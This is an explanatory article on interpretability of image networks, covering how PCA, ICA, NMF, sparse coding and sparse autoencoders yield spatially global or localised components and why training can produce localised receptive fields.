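# Global and localised components in the interpretation of deep image networks

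## What makes a component of an image representation global or localised?

An image network is a neural network that takes pictures as input, for instance to name the object in a photograph. It represents each picture internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out what those numbers stand for, and one of their standard techniques is to split each list into a weighted sum of simpler pieces, called components. People call a component global if it involves the whole picture or turns up in nearly every picture, and localised if it belongs to one small region or to a handful of pictures. Using each word for more than one property causes a good deal of confusion.

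### From an image to a table of activations

A digital photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. A network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer's output is a vector called its activation for that image, and each coordinate of the vector, a neuron or a channel, is called a unit.

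A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and keeps a separate activation vector, called a patch token, for each. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. The version studied produces 261 tokens per image, each with 768 numbers. Of these, 256 belong to patches, in a grid of 16 by 16. The other five, the cls token and four tokens called registers, belong to no patch and are used to process the image as a whole. Stacking the tokens from the 1.4 million images of ImageNet-1K as rows gives a table, called A below, with some 365 million rows and 768 columns.

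Reading A column by column, one unit at a time, often fails. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) recalls the much-repeated finding that a single neuron may respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars, and explains that a feature can lie in the joint state of several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a structural reason. Where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately, the units are special axes of the space. In a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, no operation singles out the units, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

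A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, scaled to have length one. The amount of a direction in an activation is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. In a layer of two units, the activation (5, 10) has a value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single unit is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). A researcher who considers all directions has infinitely many candidates and needs a rule for choosing a few.

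### One factorisation, several constraints

Most such rules share a form. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the concept-finding methods then in use for image classifiers all solve versions of one problem:

A ≈ UVᵀ

With n activations, p units and k components, A is an n × p table. V is p × k, and each of its columns is a component. U is n × k, and each of its rows is the code of one activation a, meaning the coefficients in the approximation a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k. The fit minimises the sum of squared errors between A and UVᵀ. In dictionary learning, V is called a dictionary and its columns are called atoms.

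This problem does not determine a unique set of components. Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generalized Low Rank Models* that multiplying one factor by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Infinitely many sets of components therefore reconstruct the data equally well. Choosing among them requires a constraint, and methods differ in the constraint they use.

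| Method | Constraint | What follows for the code |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One active atom per input; the atom is the average of a cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of V are orthogonal and of length one; order by variance | Nearly all coefficients differ from zero, with either sign |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | The coefficients are statistically independent of one another | Either sign; the classical form has as many components as dimensions |
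| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative values in U or V | Parts only add; a moderate number of coefficients are zero |
| Sparse coding | Few non-zero entries in each row of U; usually more atoms than units | A separate search finds the code of each input |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | As in sparse coding, but a small trained network computes U | One pass through the encoder gives the code |

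K-means is the most restrictive of these. With 20 atoms it can describe only 20 different activations, and an image patch showing both fur and grass has to count as one or the other. A code that can switch each of 20 atoms on or off has 2²⁰ settings, about a million. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) make this counting argument in *Representation Learning* for codes in which several atoms can be active at once.

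PCA and ICA have similar formulations but place different requirements on the coefficients. PCA makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², then x and y are uncorrelated even though x determines y exactly. ICA uses this structure beyond correlation, and usually aims for independence directly instead of minimising the reconstruction error. Gaussian data have no such structure, because uncorrelated Gaussian coefficients are already independent.

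PCA's components generally contain negative values, and *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) describes how positive and negative entries cancel when the components combine. NMF prevents this cancellation by requiring both the coefficients and the atoms to be non-negative. A itself must then have no negative entries, which holds after a ReLU but fails for most transformer activations. For those, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have mostly turned to semi-NMF, a relaxed version in which the coefficients stay non-negative but the atoms may have either sign.

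Sparse coding and SAEs are both meant to rebuild each activation from a few atoms in a large dictionary. An SAE's encoder computes the atoms' coefficients by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding an offset and applying a non-linear function. Training keeps most of these coefficients at zero in one of two ways. The older way adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The other keeps the largest few coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The SAE that Fel, Wang and colleagues trained on DINOv2 has 32,000 atoms for 768 units and allows 8 active atoms per token.

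These constraints apply to angles between atoms, signs, dependence and the number of non-zero coefficients, not to position in the picture. So if PCA of photographs gives patterns that fill the frame while sparse coding gives small local ones, the difference must come from how the constraint interacts with the image data.

### Principal component analysis step by step

PCA is the oldest of the methods and the only one in the table whose exact solution can be computed efficiently. Finding the best K-means or NMF solution is NP-hard, so in practice programs return a good solution that may not be the best. As an example, a layer of two units might produce the four activations (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6).

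1. Centre the data. The mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX/n, where X is the centred table. Each unit has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between the two is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4.
3. Take the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. They are (1, 1)/√2 with λ = 9 and (1, −1)/√2 with λ = 1.
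4. Order them by λ, which is the variance of the data along each direction. The first component carries 9/10 of the total variance and the second 1/10.

Projecting an activation onto the components then gives its code. For (8, 8) the coefficients are 3√2 ≈ 4.24 and 0. Keeping only the first component replaces both (6, 4) and (4, 6) with the mean, (5, 5), but no other single direction gives a smaller total squared error.

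Both components in this example use both units, but the procedure can also produce a component that uses only one. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same axis. A unit with large values has a large variance, which pulls the first component towards that unit's axis. For this reason, Udell and colleagues call it standard practice to divide each column by its standard deviation as well as to centre it. Many analysts skip the division when all columns share a scale, as pixels do.

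Centring subtracts the mean, and with it whatever is the same in every row. In an example from Fel, Boutin and colleagues, PCA on photographs of dogs may miss the dog's head if every photograph contains one, because a constant adds nothing to the variance.

### Three meanings of "localised"

A component is spatially localised if it occupies a small region of the image, and spatially global if it covers the whole image. In pixel space, this can be seen by looking at the component itself, because its weights form a picture of the same size as the input. In activation space, the weights are over units, which have no position in the image, so the component's location has to come from its coefficients. Arranging the values for one image from the component's column of U on the grid of patches gives a map of where the component occurs. This is possible only if the analyst worked on the separate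 patches. ICE, one of the methods that Fel, Boutin and colleagues compare, factorises the activations before the network averages over positions, so its components have a location. In their account, CRAFT, another of the methods, works on the activations after the averaging, so its components have no location.

*Over inputs.* A component that is active on few inputs is sparse, and one that is active on nearly all of them is dense.

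A component can be localised or global over units. It is unit-aligned if one unit carries it, and distributed if its weights spread over many. Neuroscientists have long argued about this distinction. An Anthropic essay on distributed representations presents four codes for coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989), ranging from "local", in which a neuron stands for one particular coloured shape, to "highly distributed".

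Authors often say "local" or "sparse" without saying which of these they mean. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares single neurons with directions across many neurons, so "local" there refers to units. The journal version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), uses the clearer term "neuron-based" in its title. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) equates the sparse coding hypothesis with the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one complex thing, however it appears. Such a cell is both sparse over inputs and unit-aligned, but a sparse code need not be unit-aligned, and SAE atoms usually are not.

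Some components of DINOv2 are localised in one sense and global in another. Three of the 32,000 atoms in the dictionary of Fel, Wang and colleagues mark whether a token lies at the left, the right or the bottom of the image. These atoms are spatially localised but dense, because each is tied to one part of the frame and they fire across the entire dataset. Hundreds of other atoms fire only on the register tokens and respond to properties of the whole scene, such as motion blur or the style of lighting. Most photographs are not blurred, so an atom for motion blur would be active on few images, even though the blur it responds to fills the frame. The "Elsewhere" atoms also cover much of the image but are active on few images, since they fire on most of the picture except the object, and only when the object is there.

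These DINOv2 atoms are also sparse, in that a typical atom is active on few tokens, but they are not unit-aligned. The Hoyer score measures how concentrated a vector's weight is. It is 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate and 0 if every coordinate has the same weight. A vector of random Gaussian numbers scores about 0.2. The atoms scored slightly above that and far below 1, so a typical atom draws on a large part of the 768 units.

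Single units that cover the whole image can be found in a much smaller network. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, to distinguish two kinds of synthetic image of 28 by 28 pixels. About half of the units developed large weights in only one small region. The others developed wave patterns that extend across the entire image. Each wave is the weight pattern of one unit, so it is both fully unit-aligned and spatially global.

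### Measures

Ingrosso and Goldt tell the two groups apart with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which physicists use to distinguish localised from extended states. For a weight vector w it is

IPR(w) = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

With 100 weights, the IPR is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, because the numerator and denominator are then equal. If all weights have the same value w, the IPR is 100w⁴/(100w²)² = 1/100 = 0.01. If the weights form a sinusoid over whole periods, sin² averages 1/2 and sin⁴ averages 3/8, so the IPR is (100 × 3/8)/(100 × 1/2)² = 37.5/2500 = 0.015. The reciprocal of the IPR can be read as an effective number of weights, which is 1, 100 and about 67 in these three cases.

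The wave is thus almost as extended as the flat pattern. The IPR is useful because it clearly separates both from a concentrated pattern. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) classifies values near 1 as localised and values near zero as not localised. Interpreting intermediate values depends on the number of weights, because the lowest possible IPR is one divided by that number. A uniform square of 5 by 5 pixels in a 28 by 28 image has an IPR of only 0.04, but this is about 31 times the minimum of 0.0013.

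The formula also does not depend on how the weights are arranged. Ten equal weights give 0.1 whether they form a compact blob or are scattered over the frame, so a researcher who finds a high value should look at a picture of the weights before calling the component local. If the vector lists pixels, the ratio measures concentration in the image, but if it lists the units of an activation layer, the ratio measures alignment with units, much as the Hoyer score does.

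For atoms in a transformer, Fel, Wang and colleagues use another measure, footprint entropy. They add up where each atom fires over 1.4 million images and compute the entropy of that distribution over the 261 token positions. An atom that always fires at the same position has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally at all positions has the maximum, about 8 bits. Most atoms have high entropy, and Fel, Wang and colleagues describe these as spatially diffuse. That description is true over the whole collection but may be false for a single image. A detector for dogs' ears might fire at only two patches per photograph, but its footprint over many photographs would be broad because the ears can be anywhere. Low entropy requires an atom to fire at much the same positions in every image, which is a stricter condition than covering a small area in each one.

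A simpler measure of sparsity is the number of active coefficients per input, written ‖u‖₀. It is 1 for K-means by definition and normally k, the total number of coefficients, for PCA. Dividing it by k makes dictionaries of different sizes comparable. Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied three of the methods to the last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and found that 95% of coefficients were exactly zero for K-means, 44% for NMF and none for PCA. In the DINOv2 dictionary, 8 of the 32,000 atoms are active, so 99.975% of coefficients are zero. The 8 is best read as an average, because the training method, batch top-k, fixes the total number of active atoms for a batch of tokens but lets the number vary between tokens.

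The number of active atoms per input measures how short the codes are, but not how often a particular atom fires. With 8 active out of 32,000, the average atom fires on one token in 4,000, yet the three position atoms in the same dictionary fire throughout the dataset. Whether a single component is dense or sparse depends on how many inputs activate it, counted along its column of U. This count depends on whether an input is a token or an image. An atom that fires on exactly one patch of every photograph is active on 0.4% of the tokens and 100% of the images.

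## Why are the principal components of images spread over the whole frame?

The principal components of photographs are patterns of light and dark that run from border to border. They take this form because the covariance between two pixels depends on the distance between them and hardly at all on where they are in the frame. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix with this property are waves.

### From shift-invariance to waves

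Most of a photograph is smooth. In *Natural Image Statistics*, Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) measured a correlation of about 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, and the correlation falls with distance. They see no reason why neighbouring pixels on the left of the picture should have a different covariance from those on the right. If position makes no difference, the covariance of the pixels at x and x′ depends only on their separation and can be written as c(x − x′). This property is called shift-invariance.

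An eigenvector is a pattern that the covariance matrix only rescales. One candidate is a wave along a row of pixels, v(x) = sin(ax + α), with frequency a and phase α. Multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix gives the sum over x of c(x − x′) sin(ax + α) at pixel x′. Hyvärinen and colleagues simplify this sum in four steps.

1. Write z for x − x′. The sum becomes Σ c(z) sin(az + ax′ + α), taken over z.
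2. Split the sine with the rule sin(p + q) = sin p cos q + cos p sin q, where p = az and q = ax′ + α.
3. Drop the terms that contain sin(az). They cancel in pairs, because c(z) = c(−z) while sin(−az) = −sin(az).
4. The remainder is [Σ c(z) cos(az)] × sin(ax′ + α).

The result is the original wave times a number, λ(a) = Σ c(z) cos(az), so the wave is an eigenvector and λ(a) is its variance. This holds for any phase α, so each frequency supplies both a sine and a cosine with the same variance. In two dimensions, the same steps give sin(ax + by + α), which is a pattern of parallel stripes whose spacing and slant depend on a and b. The sum in step 1 has to include neighbours on both sides of every pixel, but pixels at the border of a real patch lack some of these, so the components of real patches are only approximately sinusoids.

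The variances λ(a) form the power spectrum of the images, which gives the average strength of each frequency. In natural images, power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so PCA lists the broadest waves first. Hyvärinen and colleagues drew ten random samples of 32 by 32 patches, and the first component was a broad horizontal edge each time. Later components have finer stripes or checks. Far down the list, the exact form of the components depends on chance because their variances are nearly equal.

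Symmetry also explains why the components are spread over the whole frame. Shifting every image by one pixel does not change a shift-invariant covariance matrix, so a shifted copy of a component must be an equally valid component with the same variance. If a small blob were a component, all its shifted copies would be too, with the same variance. A blob contains nearly every frequency, so this can happen only if nearly all frequencies are equally strong. They are in images whose pixels are uncorrelated, where single pixels are as valid as waves, but in photographs some frequencies are much stronger than others.

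### A bump on a ring

A ring of 8 pixels has no borders, so the derivation holds exactly. Suppose each image on the ring contains one bump at a random position. The bump is two adjacent pixels with the value 1, and the other six pixels are 0.

Each pixel is on in 2 of the 8 possible images, which gives it a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. Two neighbours are on together in 1 of the 8 images, so their covariance is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. Pixels further apart are never on together, so their covariance is −1/16. With these values, a wave that completes k cycles around the ring has variance (1 + cos(πk/4))/4 for k from 1 to 4.

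| Cycles around the ring | Components | Variance of each | Joint share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sine and cosine | 0.427 | 57% |
| 2 | Sine and cosine | 0.250 | 33% |
| 3 | Sine and cosine | 0.073 | 10% |
| 0 and 4 | Flat pattern; alternating plus and minus | 0 | 0% |

The flat pattern has no variance because all the images have the same total brightness. The alternating pattern has none because every bump covers one plus and one minus, which cancel.

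Each image contains only a bump, but none of the components is a bump. The variance along the direction of a bump is 0.25, compared with 0.427 for the broadest waves. As the bump moves round the ring, the two leading coefficients change like the coordinates of a point moving round a circle, so both are needed to locate the bump. Keeping only these two components turns the bump into a broad hump, with values of 0.68 on the bump's two pixels, 0.43 on the pixels next to them, 0.07 on the next ones out, and −0.18 on the far side. An exact reconstruction takes all six waves, and with the usual sines and cosines, none of the six coefficients is zero for any image.

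K-means represents each image with a single atom, so it can reconstruct these images perfectly with 8 atoms, one for each bump. If every image contained two bumps, K-means would need 28 atoms, one for each pair, while a sparse code could still use the same 8.

PCA misses the bump because the covariance matrix does not contain enough information to identify it. We can add up the six waves with independent Gaussian coefficients of the right variances to get a collection of ripples that has no bumps but has the same covariance matrix. PCA therefore gives the same components for both collections.

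### What covariances leave out of a photograph

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, ran the corresponding test on photographs. They computed all 64 principal components of 8 by 8 patches from natural scenes, then did the same for images with the same power spectrum but random phases. In these images, each wave keeps its strength but its crests move to arbitrary places. The images look like noise, yet their components looked identical to those of the scenes. The few leading components have an orientation, but Olshausen and Field point out that this does not come from oriented structures in the scenes, since a mixture of a few low-frequency waves has an orientation anyway.

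Edges depend on the phases. As Bell and Sejnowski (1997) explain in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, a sharp step from dark to light is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases align at the edge. The power spectrum gives the strength of these waves but not their alignment. Hyvärinen and colleagues combined the phases of one photograph with the wave strengths of another, then did the reverse. Both hybrids looked more like the photograph that supplied the phases, though in one case not strongly so.

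Scrambling the phases also changes how a small filter responds. *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* compares a natural scene with a phase-scrambled copy that has the same power spectrum. A small contrast filter's responses to the original have a more peaked distribution, with more values near zero and a few large ones. A method that uses more than covariances can exploit this regularity.

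### Sparse coding of natural scenes

Olshausen and Field looked for atoms that make such peaked coefficients possible. Their method minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for every coefficient. In the main experiment the penalty is log(1 + x²), where x is the coefficient divided by a constant. For the same sum of squares, the total penalty is lower when fewer coefficients are large. Two coefficients with x = 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39, while a single coefficient with x = √2 has a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10. For each patch, the program finds the coefficients that minimise the error plus the penalties with the current atoms. After every 100 patches, it adjusts the atoms to lower the remaining error.

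The method was first tested on artificial images with known ingredients. It recovered single pixels from images made of a few bright pixels, and gratings (waves across the whole patch) from images made of a few gratings. The method therefore has no built-in preference for small atoms, so any localisation it finds in photographs is evidence about the photographs.

The photographs were ten scenes of the American northwest, 512 by 512 pixels each. Olshausen and Field first filtered them to flatten the power spectrum, because the squared error otherwise gives most weight to low frequencies. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, using about 400,000 patch presentations. Except for the few that represented low frequencies, the atoms became short, oriented patterns of light and dark at several scales, each in one part of the patch.

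They measured the sparsity of the coefficients by their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and high if most values lie near zero and a few lie far out. On the ring, the kurtosis is 3.1 for the coefficient of a bump atom and −1.5 for that of a leading wave. Training on the photographs raised the kurtosis from 7.0 with random atoms to 20.

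### Independence, and the choice that decorrelation leaves open

Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to the same problem. They cut 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects, and compared three sets of 144 filters. A filter is a list of weights used to compute one coefficient from a patch. All three sets make the coefficients uncorrelated. Infinitely many other sets would too, because any rotation of uncorrelated coefficients with variance one leaves them uncorrelated with variance one.

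PCA selects the set whose filters are orthogonal to one another, and these filters were waves across the patch. Symmetric whitening, which Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA, selects the set whose filter matrix is symmetric. These filters all had the same shape at different positions, with a centre one pixel wide and a surround of opposite sign. ICA selects the set whose outputs are as independent as possible. Its filters were small, and most had a clear orientation. The mean kurtosis of the outputs was 3.74 for PCA, 4.5 for ZCA and 10.04 for ICA.

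ZCA uses only covariances, yet its filters are even smaller than those of ICA, so covariances alone do not fully explain why principal components are spread over the whole frame. Many sets of filters are consistent with the same covariances, and PCA selects one by requiring orthogonality. However, covariances are not enough to produce oriented filters unless an analyst adds further constraints by hand. ZCA filters for photographs have no preferred orientation, and oriented filters appeared only when the method used higher-order statistics.

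"Component" can mean either a filter or an atom, which is the pattern that a coefficient adds to the reconstruction. The two have the same shape in PCA but not in ICA. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on unfiltered photographs, the filters were localised, but the atoms had non-zero values all over the patch, with most of their contrast along one oriented strip. When they ran it on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the atoms were localised too. Whether a paper reports that ICA gives local components therefore depends on the preprocessing and on whether its pictures show filters or atoms.

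Sparsity favours small oriented filters because their outputs are close to zero on most patches. A wave-shaped filter adds up contributions from the whole patch, and something in the patch nearly always contributes. A small filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives almost nothing on sky, wall or skin, and a large value when a boundary crosses it. Lengthening the filter along the boundary increases its response to edges at that angle, while contributions from edges at other angles partly cancel, so it responds strongly to even fewer patches. In reconstruction, one well-placed atom can replace the many aligned waves that an edge would otherwise require.

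Boundaries can lie anywhere, so a different small set of atoms is active in each patch. Hyvärinen (2014) contrasts this with PCA in *Natural Image Statistics*, a set of slides with the same title as the book, and adds that for images ICA is sparse coding. Bell and Sejnowski's ICA algorithm has this link to sparse coding built in, since its non-linear function suits independent coefficients that are more peaked than a Gaussian. Networks can also develop localised weights through ordinary training, without a sparsity penalty.

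This explanation assumes that the output of a wave filter is a sum of many independent contributions. Such a sum should be close to Gaussian, with a kurtosis near 0, but Bell and Sejnowski measured 3.74. The contributions from different parts of a patch must therefore depend on one another. Some patches have strong contrast nearly everywhere and others have almost none, which makes the output of a filter of any shape peaked.

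### Faces, where each pixel has its own meaning

The shift argument fails for photographs cropped and scaled so that the eyes always fall on the same pixels. Sirovich and Kirby (1987) applied PCA to such pictures in *Low-dimensional Procedure for the Characterization of Human Faces*, and found that a short list of coefficients describes a face well. The components look like blurred faces and are called eigenfaces. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, identified people by comparing these lists. Their system was right in about 96% of cases when the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted and 64% when the size of the face changed. A change of size moves the eyes and mouth to other pixels, which breaks the alignment that eigenfaces depend on.

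Eigenfaces also cover the whole frame, although they are not waves. To see why, suppose the brightness of the eye region has a variance of 2, that of the mouth region has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. PCA then returns each region as a separate component. Now add a change of lighting that affects both regions equally, with a variance of 3. The eye region has a total variance of 5 and the mouth region 4, and their covariance is 3. The components become (0.76, 0.65), with a variance of 7.5, and (0.65, −0.76), with a variance of 1.5. The leading component is now the overall brightness, and the other is a contrast between eyes and mouth.

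If all the covariances are positive, the leading component has the same sign at every pixel, however many pixels there are. Every later component must mix positive and negative weights to be orthogonal to it. The leading components of a face collection therefore capture whatever changes many pixels at once, such as the direction of the light or the outline of the hair. This variation is real, but it may depend more on how the photographer took the pictures than on who is in them.

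In *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (NMF), Lee and Seung (1999) removed the negative weights and factorised 2,429 faces of 19 by 19 pixels into 49 components. Many of the NMF components were small patches resembling parts of a face, such as eyes, noses and mouths, whereas the PCA components covered the whole face and had both positive and negative values. Their explanation is that a component with a mouth in the wrong place would spoil the reconstruction, because nothing could cancel the mouth.

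But non-negativity does not guarantee that the components are parts. On the ring, the 8 bumps and the 8 single pixels both reconstruct every image exactly without negative numbers, and NMF favours neither. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, treat the problem geometrically. Non-negative images are points in the region where all coordinates are zero or more, and NMF looks for a cone within this region that contains all the points. If the points stay away from the region's boundary, there is room to tilt the cone, so many sets of components fit equally well.

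Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF has a unique answer, consisting of the true parts, if three conditions hold. Each image must be a non-negative sum of parts, each in one of several positions. Every part in every position must have a pixel that belongs to it alone, and the collection must contain all combinations of positions. A stick figure with four limbs, each with four possible positions, meets these conditions if the collection contains all 4⁴ = 256 pictures, and NMF with 16 components can then recover the limbs. If the figure also has a torso that never moves, NMF no longer isolates the limbs. Each picture uses exactly four limb components, so adding a quarter of the torso to each of the 16 reconstructs every picture perfectly, but each component then shows a limb with a faint torso attached.

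Photographs of faces do not meet these conditions. Cheeks and mouths blend into each other, so no pixel belongs to only one of them, and no collection shows every pair of eyes with every mouth. Lee and Seung found parts empirically in their collection, and no theorem guarantees that the same method would find them in another.

### How much do edge filters improve a code?

The early studies suggested that edge filters suit natural images because they remove redundancy that PCA leaves. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured how much of this redundancy they remove. They took about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs, in both colour and grey, and compared ICA with PCA, symmetric whitening and a random decorrelation. The random decorrelation whitens the data and then applies an arbitrary rotation, so its filters have no regular structure. They measured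 redundancy by the multi-information, which is the sum of the coefficients' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and is zero if the coefficients are independent.

Random decorrelation removed 4.07 bits per coefficient from the colour patches and 3.13 from the grey ones. ICA removed a further 0.13 and 0.08 bits, or 3.20% and 2.39% of the total reduction. PCA's advantage over the random filters was 1.52% and 1.12%, so ICA was less than two percentage points ahead of PCA. Larger patches gave similar results.

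ICA did worse than PCA in a test closer to image compression, which measured how many bits a code needs for a given reconstruction error. PCA needed up to 1 bit less per coefficient than ICA for the same error. Rounding the coefficients divides the space of images into small boxes. These boxes can be cubes when the components are orthogonal, as in PCA, which keeps the rounding error low. ICA's components aren't orthogonal, so its boxes are slanted and the rounding error is larger.

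Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a two-parameter model that uses no filters. It describes the length of the whitened patch vector, which is roughly the patch's contrast, and treats all directions alike. The model needed 1.67 bits per coefficient for colour patches, against 1.78 for ICA and 1.95 for random decorrelation. For grey patches the figures were 1.65, 1.85 and 1.94. Variation in contrast thus accounts for more of the higher-order structure than filter shape does, which fits the high kurtosis of Bell and Sejnowski's wave filters.

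A shuffling test confirmed that the ICA coefficients are not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues randomly swapped each coefficient's values between patches, which removes any dependence between coefficients, and then computed the random filters' outputs from the shuffled coefficients. These outputs were nearly Gaussian, whereas those from the real patches were strongly peaked.

These results are careful, but they do not settle how much structure images contain. An earlier study reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA on the same colour photographs, and Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce that figure or find the cause of the difference. They also restrict their conclusion to linear filters. They cite Chandler and Field's estimate that photographs contain more higher-order than second-order structure, and they expect non-linear models to capture more of the higher-order structure.

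The objection removes one argument for using local components in interpretation. Sets of filters that look entirely different encode natural patches almost equally well, so a good fit or a short code does not establish that a photograph is a sum of independent edges. PCA is the better choice for preserving pixel values with few bits. Edges can still matter, because bits are a poor measure of what people recognise. Phase-scrambled noise has all the same covariances as a photograph but shows no object, and Eichhorn and colleagues hold that higher-order structure is crucial for perception. Preferring local components therefore requires a direct test of whether people can interpret them.

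## When does training give a network localised features?

Ordinary training only reduces the errors a network makes on its task. Unlike sparse coding and ICA, it does not reward sparse or independent coefficients, but it can still produce local patterns. In small networks this has happened when the images had a particular kind of structure beyond their covariances and the network learned its task well. On images without such structure, the weights became waves, as in PCA.

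Most of the evidence comes from fully connected networks, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. The design of such a network doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours, so training would go just as well if the pixels of all images were scrambled in the same way. A first-layer unit with large weights in only one small region must therefore have acquired this pattern through training.

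### Sharp edges and a Gaussian control

The synthetic images of Ingrosso and Goldt start as Gaussian noise, with a covariance of exp(−(d/ξ)²) between pixels a distance d apart. The images wrap around at their borders, so their statistics are exactly shift-invariant. Each pixel value z then becomes ψ(gz), divided by a constant that keeps the variance at one. The function ψ is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. A small gain g leaves the image nearly Gaussian and blurry, while a large g pushes most pixels towards one of two values, which creates sharp boundaries between light and dark areas.

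The two classes differ in the correlation length ξ, which is 2.8 pixels in one and 5.6 in the other. Each of the network's 100 hidden units applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and the network averages the results. It received a new image at every training step, so it could not memorise examples. Its accuracy exceeded 98%. Half of the units became localised and detected the longer correlations, while the other half became wave-like and detected the shorter ones. In further runs, the localised units had similar shapes at different positions and together covered the image.

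For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew Gaussian images with the same covariance as the sharp-edged images of each class, measured after the S-shaped function was applied. Differences in covariance therefore cannot explain differences in the results. The network was slightly less accurate on the Gaussian images, and its units again split evenly into detectors of long and short correlations. But every unit became a mixture of waves, and the inverse participation ratios stayed near zero throughout training. Shift-invariant images and a task that separates two correlation lengths are therefore not enough for localisation. The sharp-edged images also had higher-order structure, and only they produced localised units.

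### What changes during training

Ingrosso and Goldt followed the process in a smaller network, with 8 hidden units and one-dimensional inputs of 400 pixels. Early in training, its error matched the prediction of a theory that treats each unit's weighted sum as a Gaussian variable and so uses only means and covariances. At that stage, networks trained on the Gaussian images and on sharp-edged images had learned only from second-order statistics, and both had the same error on sharp-edged images.

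After about 40,000 steps the Gaussian prediction failed, and at the same time the weights began to localise. The excess kurtosis of the weighted sums, which had been close to zero, became negative. This is the opposite of sparse coding, where local atoms have coefficients with a high positive kurtosis. A spatially localised unit covers a small area, which in a two-toned image is nearly always clearly light or clearly dark. Its weighted sum is therefore seldom near zero, so its response is not sparse.

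To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt reduced the network to a single unit with a simplified non-linear function. Its weights w then change at a rate of the form

a·Cw + b·ΔT(w, w, w)

where C is the covariance matrix, and a and b are coefficients that depend on the state of the unit and the class. ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant. For any four pixels, it is the average product of their values minus the part that their pairwise covariances account for, and it is zero for Gaussian data.

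Waves are eigenvectors of C, so the term with C only strengthens or weakens each wave, and eventually a few waves remain. With both terms, the unit became more localised as the gain g increased. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the non-Gaussian part, the unit did not localise at any gain. They also decomposed ΔT into a sum of simple patterns. For sharp-edged images, these patterns were small bumps spread over the input, and the width of the unit's weights closely matched the width of the leading bump.

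Localisation was less stable when they trained the second layer as well. Units localised early, but later acquired an additional wave component.

### Which departures from Gaussian data produce localisation?

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant turn this result into a condition on the data in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*. They analyse one ReLU unit that should output 1 for images with the longer correlation length and 0 for the others. They assume that the images are shift-invariant, that an image and its negative are equally likely, and that distant pixels are almost independent. With two further assumptions about how one pixel's value affects the rest, the weights early in training follow

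(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(s) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w, with s = Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)

Here τ is the learning rate, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Multiplying w by Σ₁ replaces each weight with a weighted sum over its neighbourhood, so s is large where neighbouring weights are all large. The term with Σ₀ + Σ₁ limits the overall size of the weights. The function φ acts on each entry of s separately, and its form depends only on the distribution of a single pixel's values.

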